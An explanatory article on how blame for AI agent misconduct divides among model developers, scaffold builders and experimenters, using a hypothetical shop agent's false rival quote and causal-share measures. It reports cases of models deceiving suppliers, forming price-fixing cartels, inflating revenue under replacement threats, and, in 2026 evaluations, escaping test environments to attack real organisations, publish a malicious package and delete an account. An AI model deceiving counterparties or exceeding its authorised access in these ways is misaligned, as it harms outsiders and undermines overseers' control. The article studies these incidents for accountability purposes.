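# Dividing responsibility for AI agent misconduct among model developers, scaffold builders and experimenters

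## The parties behind an AI agent and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with a tool such as email or a web browser, and reading the result. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that an agent decides for itself how to achieve what its users want, whereas older software followed a fixed script. Organisations deployed many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

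Some AI agents have done things that would be wrong if a person did them, such as deceiving someone. Calling these acts agent misconduct leaves open whether the agent itself is to blame. Several organisations are usually involved in building and running one agent. A company trained the model, another firm may have written the software that lets the model act, and somebody decided to run the agent and told it what to achieve. When the agent harms someone, each of them can blame the others. This is already a practical problem. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

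### A false quote from a shop agent

In a hypothetical case, a research group tests whether an AI agent can run a small shop. It rents a kiosk in an office lobby, buys access to a model from a large AI lab and runs the model inside an agent program from a software firm. It tells the agent to make as much profit as possible in three months. In the second week, a coffee wholesaler who has never heard of the experiment quotes $9 a bag for 200 bags. The agent falsely replies that a rival distributor has offered $8. The wholesaler lowers its price to $8 and earns $200 less on the order.

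The wholesaler is an outsider, meaning a person or organisation affected by the agent that never agreed to take part in the experiment.

The case resembles what models have done in tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". Claude Opus 5 later made up competitors' quotes too, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The suppliers in both tests were simulated, so nobody lost money. Fable 5 also reasoned at one point that its customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so the tests are weak evidence of how often it would deceive a real wholesaler.

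In the shop, the model supplied the wording of the email. A model on its own only turns text into more text and cannot send anything. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing, then rewards some outputs and penalises others. This training gives the model dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. A lab can aim for honesty and still end up with a model that bluffs when it haggles. Dispositions also differ between models. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

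The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. In the shop, it collected the wholesaler's last message, the agent's notes and a list of available tools, and passed them to the model. The model responded with a request to use the email tool. The scaffold then sent the email without anyone's approval, though its builder could have made it hold every message to a supplier until someone approved it. Scaffolds also condense long histories to fit what a model can read at once, and a bad summary could turn an old quote from the same wholesaler into a rival's offer. The false sentence would then be a mistake rather than a bluff, though the wholesaler could not tell which from the email, and the search for fault would shift from the model towards the scaffold.

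The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an agent receives before it starts work. In this case, it included a profit target but no instruction about honesty.

Safeguards are filters and monitors that block harmful use. A lab's filter might catch a request for help with a weapon, but it would miss a false claim in an ordinary sales email, because detecting the falsehood requires facts outside the text. A check inside the scaffold that compared every claimed quote with the stored emails would have had a better chance of catching it. Evaluators sometimes have safeguards switched off to see what a model does without them, and whoever makes that choice also contributes to the outcome.

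Anthropic concludes that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together. A company that trains models has an interest in turning some attention away from the model. But Liu (2026) comes to much the same view in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report that compares agent systems from several makers. He argues that capability belongs to the model and harness as a pair. He cites an older result in which GPT-3.5's score on a coding test rose from 48.1% to 95.1% once engineers put it in an agent loop, which was higher than the newer GPT-4 scored without one.

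### Three parties and what each decides

The simplest way to tell the parties apart is to ask who made which decision.

| Party | What it decides | In the shop case | Nearest role in the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's dispositions and the terms of access to it | The lab | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Scaffold builder | Tools, memory and permissions | The software firm | Provider of an AI system |
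| Experimenter | Whether to run the agent, its goal and where it may act | The research group | Deployer |

The last column lists the legal roles that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds in the Act, which match the parties only loosely. The Act makes a company a provider when it puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, but a research group that writes a scaffold for a single experiment is a scaffold builder even if it never sells a copy.

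The system prompt shows why responsibility is better assigned by decisions than by job titles. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, assigns prompt design to the application developer. But in the shop example, the software firm supplied a template and the research group entered the profit target. Choosing the goal is the experimenter's decision, even if someone else enters it in the prompt.

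Some organisations do not fit neatly into one row. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a growing class of firms that adapt or integrate other companies' models, and finds that the lines between actors are often blurry. If the software firm had trained the lab's model further on sales transcripts, it would have taken over part of the model developer's job, and it might have caused any increase in the model's tendency to bluff.

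### Three arrangements

Often a lab sells access to its model on standard terms and may not know that the shop exists. The AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several labs work on open-ended goals, has roughly this arrangement. The parties in such cases know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that users understand best what they will do with a system but may not know of failures that others identified further back in the supply chain. In the invented case, the lab may know how often its model bluffs, but only the research group knows that the agent is dealing with a real coffee wholesaler.

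A lab can also be a partner in the experiment. In *Project Vend* (2025), for example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office. If the lab in the coffee case had helped choose the profit target and read the agent's messages every week, it would have known nearly everything the research group knew. It would then be partly the experimenter as well as the model developer.

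One organisation may also hold every role, as when a lab tests an unreleased model in its own scaffold, on a task of its own choosing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts AI incidents by who held which position, counts a provider that tests its own system before release as the deployer. It also counts an outside researcher who tests a system already on the market as the deployer of that system. Inside the lab, the people who trained the model may have warned about bluffing and the people who ran the shop may have ignored them, but the wholesaler has little reason to care which team was responsible.

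Publicity about a deployment does not always make clear which arrangement applies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. A company with one of these machines could be a host, a customer, the supplier of the model, a partner, or several of these at once. Determining its role requires finding out who made which decisions.

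### Four kinds of responsibility

People who argue about responsibility for AI often mean different things by "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes being a cause, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. For an agent's misconduct, it helps to separate four questions while keeping role duties in mind, because people can only neglect duties they had.

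Causal contribution is the difference a party's act or omission made to whether the harm happened. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For the lost $200, one such set might be a model prone to bluffing, a scaffold that sends emails unchecked, a profit target with no rule about honesty, and a wholesaler willing to match a rival's price. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not suffice. All three parties therefore count as causes, as does the wholesaler's willingness to bargain, which nobody would criticise. The test identifies the contributors to an outcome without ranking them.

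Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for one's own conduct. According to Porter and colleagues, a party is blameworthy only if, besides being a cause of the outcome, it could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or a decent standard of care. Suppose the lab had trained its model hard against deception, tested it in thousands of negotiations, published how often it still bluffed, and advised customers to review outgoing messages. If the model still wrote the email, the lab contributed to the loss but may deserve no blame for it.

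A party can also deserve criticism without having caused any loss. Suppose the research group read that advice and ignored it, but the wholesaler happened to refuse the discount. The group was still careless and deserves criticism for exposing the wholesaler to the risk.

Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right, and a party can have it without having done anything wrong. A post on the University of Oxford's Uehiro blog recommends deciding in advance who must explain what to whom, and treats blame as a further question. In the shop case, even a careful research group would owe the wholesaler an explanation and a correction, because otherwise the wholesaler might never learn that the rival offer did not exist. The group could not give the whole explanation alone, because different parties hold the records that *LAAF* lists. The model's provider has the evaluation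 reports, the application's developer has the application logs, and the organisation that deployed it has the audit trails, so each is answerable for its own part.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to accept a penalty, and the law sets the conditions for it. A claim in negligence, as Porter and colleagues set it out, needs a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. The careless research group whose wholesaler refused to give in would therefore escape such a claim. Other rules can make people liable even if they were not careless. Strict liability can apply to the maker of a defective product, and vicarious liability to an employer whose employee commits a wrong. Contracts can extend liability further. If the research group had insurance, the insurer might owe money over an email it had no part in.

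Porter and colleagues attribute only two kinds of responsibility to an AI system, being a cause and having tasks. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They also hold that it is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act other than it does. This is a philosophical position, though a widely shared one. If it is right, a company that says "the AI did it" has named a cause but has not passed its own duties to anyone.

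### Why the division is hard

Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, are unsure whether existing liability law can deal with harm from general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. In an experiment, the deployer and the user are often the same group. Responsibility for a car is also shared among many suppliers, but investigators can usually find the part that failed.

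With an agent, they often cannot trace the harm to a particular design choice. Researchers have no reliable way to explain why a model produced a given output, and companies keep much of their training data and safety testing private. The shop's log would contain the false email, but it would not show whether the bluff came from the original training text, from later training that rewarded good business results, or from the profit target. The wholesaler would not even have the log. Bengio and colleagues also describe an incentive problem, in which a company has less reason to spend money on preventing harm that falls on third parties.

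Control is also divided. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some faults are best fixed in the model, because one repair there is more reliable than separate repairs by every firm that builds on it. But only someone close to the shop can decide whether the agent should be writing to real wholesalers at all. The same paper cites cases in which software providers shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this works badly when the people held responsible lack practical control. The problem grows when agents deal with each other. If the wholesaler's reply had also come from an agent, there would be a second developer, scaffold and set of instructions to examine. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility is hard to attribute cleanly when agents trigger one another's behaviour, and calls clarifying it a central unresolved challenge.

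*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists about responsibility for addressing 24 risks. In the median response, developers of general-purpose models were highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the risks, and users and affected people were moderately responsible at most. These ratings concern who should prevent harm, so they cannot establish who deserves blame for a particular email. Governments sometimes start with deployers instead. Singapore wrote the framework in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to guide organisations that deploy agents.

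After an accident, blame often falls on the person closest to it. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and there were also well-documented engineering failures, but only the driver was held criminally liable. In the coffee shop case, that person would be whichever member of the research group was supposed to be watching the agent's outbox that week.

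## Measuring each party's causal contribution

In the coffee shop case, the lab, the software firm and the research group all helped cause the false quote. Working out how much each contributed is harder, and the answer depends partly on the measure chosen.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, the usual starting point in law and philosophy, a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the research group had never rented the kiosk, nobody would have emailed the wholesaler, so renting the kiosk counts as a cause of the email.

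The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so the test counts neither throw as a cause. Likewise, if a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so no vote counts as a cause.

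The shop case can have this structure too. So far, every factor in it has been necessary for the loss. Suppose instead that a model disposed to lie sends false quotes whenever the scaffold doesn't check them, even without a profit goal. If the scaffold does check them, the model gets a false quote through only when it has a profit goal, because otherwise it doesn't try enough wordings to find one that the check misses. A false quote therefore gets through if the model is disposed to lie and either it has a profit goal or the scaffold lacks a check. All three conditions hold in the shop.

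Under the but-for test, the model's disposition to lie is a cause because the lie would not have gone out without it. The research group's profit goal fails the test because, with a neutral goal, the lie would still have gone out for lack of a check. The software firm's omission of a check also fails because, with a check in place, the lie would still have gone out because of the profit goal. The test therefore identifies the lab's model as the only cause of the three, and the research group and the software firm can each avoid responsibility by citing the other's contribution.

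### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern avoid this result by treating a factor as a cause, roughly, if it is decisive or would become decisive after other changes to the situation. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

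In the shop, the model's disposition is already decisive, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. The profit goal becomes decisive only after one change, adding a check to the scaffold, so its degree is 1/2. The missing check also has a degree of 1/2, because it becomes decisive only if the goal is made neutral.

These numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total. They also don't depend on how many other people were equally decisive. Each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1 whether the result was 1–0 or 100–99, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Still, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment on responsibility within groups in which the measure predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did.

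### Dividing one lie into shares

The Shapley value produces shares. It comes from economics, where it was originally meant to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who jointly created it. To calculate it, one adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three factors), and credits each factor with the change its addition makes.

| Order of arrival | Factor that completes the lie |
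|---|---|
| Disposition, profit goal, missing check | Profit goal |
| Disposition, missing check, profit goal | Missing check |
| Profit goal, disposition, missing check | Disposition |
| Profit goal, missing check, disposition | Disposition |
| Missing check, disposition, profit goal | Disposition |
| Missing check, profit goal, disposition | Disposition |

Adding the disposition triggers the lie in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The profit goal and the missing check get 1/6 each.

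The two measures disagree because Chockler and Halpern's assesses each factor separately, while the Shapley value divides one outcome among all of them. Chockler and Halpern's measure counts the fewest changes needed to make a factor decisive. For the profit goal, that is one change, however unusual the resulting situation would be. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The profit goal makes a difference in only one of the six orders, when the disposition is already present and the scaffold still has its check. If all three factors had been necessary, each would have had a degree of responsibility of 1 but a Shapley share of 1/3.

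Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, support the Shapley value by showing that it is the only way to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members that has several properties they consider desirable. According to *MACIE* (2025), typical properties are that the shares add up to the total effect and that identical contributors get identical shares. But Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that dividing blame this way can fail to give agents an incentive to perform better, which is another desirable property. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey, cautions that a responsibility score may have no meaning beyond ranking the causes. In the shop, both measures rank the model's disposition first and the other two factors equal second,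 and that ranking is easier to defend than either set of fractions.

### From one lie to rates of lying

Real agents lie in some runs and not in others, so researchers compare rates. The rates below are invented.

| | Neutral goal | Profit goal |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1% | 5% |
| Model A | 2% | 30% |

Suppose the research group ran model A with a profit goal, and the alternative was model B with a neutral goal. The group's choices raised the rate of lying from 1% to 30%, an increase of 29 points. Switching to model A first raises the rate to 2%, and adding the profit goal then raises it to 30%, so the model's share is 1 point and the goal's is 28. Adding the profit goal first raises the rate to 5%, and switching to model A then raises it to 30%, so the model's share is 25 points and the goal's is 4. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which attributes 13 points to the model and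 16 to the goal.

The shares move so much because most of the rise requires both model A and the profit goal. Changing only the model adds 1 point and changing only the goal adds 4. The other 24 points are what statisticians call an interaction. The Shapley value splits them equally between the model and the goal, but that is a convention. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which separates the effects of models and harnesses on medical tasks, reports the interaction separately but also counts all of it in what it calls the "harness share". Counting the whole interaction toward the goal in the same way would give the goal 28 of the 29 points.

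The shares also depend on which model is used for comparison. Suppose the alternative had been a model C that never lies under either goal. The rise is then 30 points, of which the model's average share is 16 and the goal's is 14, so the model's share is now larger. The lab would prefer a comparison with model B, and the research group one with model C. Which comparison is fair depends on what the research group could reasonably have used instead, which can't be determined from the rates.

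### How researchers obtain the rates

The basic method is to swap one component, keep everything else the same and run the agent many times. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 workplace scenarios in which breaking a rule could help an agent reach its target. One version of each scenario only stated the target and why it mattered, while the other told the agent to make sure the target was met. The firmer wording raised gpt-oss-120b's misconduct rate from 27.5% of runs to 45.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, a difference of one run in 40. The effect of the wording therefore depended on the model, an interaction like the one in the invented table. Claude Opus 4.7, like model C, showed no misconduct, in 80 runs.

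In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents run the firms in a simulated coffee supply chain, including two rival roasters. When the agents were told only to maximise profit, no agent under evaluation messaged its rival. The researchers then gave both roasters a $20,000 revenue target and threatened to replace them if they missed it. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they inflated their revenue in all three runs by selling each other coffee at absurd prices. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second firm, it refused, and no such trades took place in three runs. Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or forbade the practice also reduced the number of these trades to zero.

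The simulation's accounting rules also mattered. Under a profit target, inflated trades occurred in all three runs when the rules let firms keep overpriced stock on their books at full value, but in only one of three when the rules required a revaluation. So the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the design of the environment each changed the outcome, and in the shop different parties would make these decisions. Three runs per condition are enough to reveal effects this large but too few to estimate a rate.

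An experiment that varies only one factor can give a misleading impression of the others. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares runs that differ only in whether the agent's target keeps rising. Agents with a steady target followed the rules, while agents with a rising target began to break them once the target exceeded what a compliant agent could achieve. The paper attributes the harm to the pressure rather than to the models' capability. Pressure made the difference between those runs, but a model that refused to break the rules would also have prevented the violations.

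The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes more than 600,000 runs of 23 models, in which researchers switched 12 features of the situation on or off at random. Giving a model an explicit goal changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, and so did suggesting that the people involved had different aims. About half of the variation came from factors that would matter to an AI pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to shut it down, and half from other factors. The institute warns that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The same warning applies to any division between parties, since an investigator who tests five features of the prompt and one of the scaffold is likely to find more causes in the prompt.

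Studies that swap scaffolds mostly measure task success rather than misconduct, and they reach different conclusions about how much the scaffold matters. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds that changing the model moved scores by 16.8 percentage points, while changing the scaffold moved them by at most 7.2. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the model, though they limit the claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. Both could be right, because the model will account for more of the variation in a study that mixes weak and strong models.

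Which of two models performs better can depend on the harness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several models in each of four harnesses in *When Agents Fail*, a study of 52,168 runs. On one coding benchmark, MiniMax M3 outscored DeepSeek V4 Flash by 62.8 to 32.2 in the OpenCode harness, but DeepSeek scored higher in the Codex CLI harness, by 36.1 to 30.6.

### Rerunning a single incident

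A rate describes how an agent tends to behave, but the wholesaler wants to know about one email. Researchers can investigate that email by restoring the situation just before the agent wrote it, changing one thing, such as the profit goal, and letting the agent continue. Anthropic has rerun transcripts of its own incidents.

One rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) therefore recommends rerunning a model many times from a chosen point in its written reasoning. In tests where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the model did next. An investigator who had only read the reasoning might have mistaken those sentences for the motive.

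Chance can also make a correction look more useful than it was. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with a placebo. It replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times, then restores the original action as the placebo and lets the agent continue another five times. If the agent succeeded in four runs after the correction and one after the placebo, the correction would get credit for 60 percentage points rather than 80. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also points out that redrawing one decision redraws every later decision that involves chance, so a better outcome may be due to something that happened afterwards.

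These methods need the same model, the same scaffold and a copy of the environment. The wholesaler has none of them, and the research group might not have the model either if the lab has since withdrawn it.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

Where nobody can rerun the agent, investigators must work from its log. In automated failure attribution, an AI model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark of 184 failures by teams of AI agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

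Two later studies tested whether better records and newer models help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the record the AI judge received. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on the 2025 benchmark.

| Study | What the AI judge had | Right agent | Right step |
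|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents' outputs, best methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Short logs, Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Long logs, Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Better records clearly help. Access to what each agent had read and how the system was set up nearly doubled the accuracy of finding the right step. Newer models also help, but on the long logs, which averaged 29 steps, no model that Zheng and colleagues tested found the right step more than 39.3% of the time. That is too unreliable to decide a dispute over money, though it could help a human investigator decide where to look first.

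Even a perfect score at naming the right agent would not separate the lab's contribution from the software firm's, because the "agents" in these benchmarks are often copies of one model with different instructions. In the 2025 benchmark, for example, every agent in the automatically generated teams ran on GPT-4o. The benchmarks also mostly contain failed tasks rather than deception.

The correct answers also depend on conventions. Zhang and colleagues use a but-for test in which the decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen and colleagues assign responsibility to a later checker if it missed a mistake it was supposed to catch. If the software firm had installed a check on outgoing emails and it had missed the false quote, Zhang and colleagues would attribute the failure to the model's email, and Chen and colleagues to the scaffold's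 check.

### The responsibility tensor

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn causal evidence into responsibility scores. Provenance here is a record linking each step of a run to the components and parties behind it. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability of the harm with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. The party's responsibility is proportional to this difference if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The scores must add up to 1, including a remainder for institutions, which could have closed the gap through standards or monitoring.

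The responsibility tensor is a three-way table with an entry for every combination of party, harm and dimension. Hu and colleagues suggest eight dimensions, namely law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. A party's overall score for a harm is the weighted average of its entries across the dimensions.

The causal part has the same problem as the but-for test. In the version of the shop case where the profit goal and the missing check are each enough to cause the lie, removing either one leaves the probability of the lie at 1. The research group and the software firm therefore each have zero causal contribution, and so zero responsibility, even if both foresaw the lie. Hu and colleagues include a rule against evasion, but it covers only parties whose causal contribution is above zero. A Shapley calculation would avoid this problem, but it would require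 testing many more combinations.

The weights affect the result more than the formula suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software firm's entry is 0.2 for law and 0.8 for professionalism, and that only these two dimensions count. The firm's score is 0.35 if law has three-quarters of the weight and 0.65 if professionalism does. Hu and colleagues leave the weights to "domain-specific governance" and call the method for setting them an open research question. They suggest that data on past harms could help update the weights. Such data might show which precautions work, but not how much professional duties should count relative to legal ones.

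People also have to fill in the entries by judgement. In the paper's worked example, a monitor flags a web-browsing agent for a misdirected search, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to a developer's failure to specify where the agent should search. The log can show what the agent typed, but whether the developer ought to have prevented it depends on what we expect of developers. Hu and colleagues reply to such worries that explicit weights at least make disagreements about values visible. This is an advantage over a single unexplained score, but the parties would still have to agree on the weights before an incident, when none of them yet knows which weights would favour it.

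### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Blame depends partly on what a party knew, which a causal share doesn't measure. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected to bear, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure still leaves out a party's intentions and the alternatives it had, both of which matter for moral criticism.

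Causal shares can also be large for people who did nothing wrong. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that the Shapley value may assign more blame to those who contribute more to a shared task. In the shop, the wholesaler's willingness to match a rival's price is a fourth factor in the $200 loss. Repeating the Shapley calculation with four factors gives 5/12 each to the model's disposition and the wholesaler's willingness, and 1/12 each to the profit goal and the missing check. The wholesaler only believed an ordinary business email, but its causal share of its own loss is about $83, five times that of the research group's profit goal.

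## How the parties explained the failed AI evaluations of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a British government institute reported that models under test had attacked real organisations, although the testers had meant them to attack only practice targets. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to break into a computer set up for the purpose and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. When the models got stuck, some looked for the flag on strangers' computers.

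On July 21, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that both companies had run these tests without the safeguards they add to public models.

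Anthropic's three cases took place in test environments built by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI labs. Two other incidents became known soon afterwards, one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and one involving the Philadelphia police. The parties' roles differed from case to case.

| | Irregular's environments | AISI's test | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the two models that misbehaved | Anthropic |
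| Builder of the test environment | Irregular | AISI | Anthropic |
| Experimenter | Anthropic, with Irregular's help | AISI | Anthropic |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Open on purpose |

### What Anthropic and Irregular each set up

Irregular built the simulated networks and invented the companies that the models were supposed to attack. Anthropic supplied the models and ran them without the filters that normally block hacking. In its prompt, Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment had a live connection. Anthropic attributed this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said that neither firm knew about the connection until late July.

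It is still unclear who misunderstood what. In August, Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. If some of Irregular's tests have access and others don't, somebody had to tell Anthropic which kind this was, or Anthropic had to ask. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup.

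The firms also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions named the target and gave its address inside the simulated network, and that the models went after a real website without being told to. Anthropic says the prompts never limited where the model could search. Both descriptions can be true, since a prompt can name one target without ruling out others. Irregular's description suggests that the model departed from its instructions, while Anthropic's suggests that the instructions were incomplete. It is unclear which firm could have added the missing limit, because Anthropic calls the prompt "our evaluation prompt" but Irregular says that it, Irregular, gives models their objectives.

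The models behaved differently from one another. In one exercise, the name of Irregular's invented company happened to match a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, and in one run it deleted a user's account. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a credential that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. It broke into a stranger's system instead, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

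In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the command for giving up didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model eventually got into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. Irregular had built the environment, but Anthropic was responsible for the broken command, so both had built part of the scaffold.

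### The first explanations

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is one in which the model's own dispositions are at fault. Anthropic argued that Claude had believed the prompt, which said there was no internet access. If that were true, every computer Claude could reach would be part of the exercise, which was to attack computers. On this account, the models did what their testers asked, acting on a false belief the testers had given them.

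This account did not fit Opus 4.7 well, because the model had recognised that the company was real. Anthropic said Opus 4.7 had assumed the company was part of the challenge. The July post also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, regardless of what it believed.

Irregular went further in playing down the models' part. It concluded that the attack on the website with the matching name revealed nothing particularly notable about "the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". It reasoned that most leading models could easily have broken in because the website lacked several common protections. This is a good reason to think that the break-in reveals little about a model's skill, but it doesn't explain why a model would attack a stranger's website.

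Irregular had a better argument available, because it reported that models from a few of its customers had targeted the same website, and the common factor in those tests was the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly blamed the evaluation supply chain for Anthropic's four cases. But a failing shared by several developers' models is still a failing, and each developer could point to the others' models, much as each voter in the 11–0 election could point to the other voters. Irregular also put the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so an open connection alone was usually not enough to produce an attack.

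### Why Anthropic revised its account

Anthropic changed its position in two steps. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 31, described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that called the problems biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could do harm). Anthropic conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based on what Claude said it believed.

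In one test, researchers took each response that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed it, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way. The model was therefore able to recognise a real system, but rarely did so while working on the task.

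The researchers also edited the evidence and reran the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. That second share should have fallen if Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely thought the internet was fake. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

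In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a sign that newer models behave better. But when the researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns.

Anthropic also looked for causes in its training, though it found no single root cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks, with a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable, so it released that one. It now calls dropping the tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

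Some of the reruns suggest that the prompt and the harness contributed to the misconduct. When the researchers added proof that Opus 4.7's target was a real business, the model's rate of engagement with the target fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the website forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When the research model was offered a way to give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The testers could have made any of these changes with very little effort.

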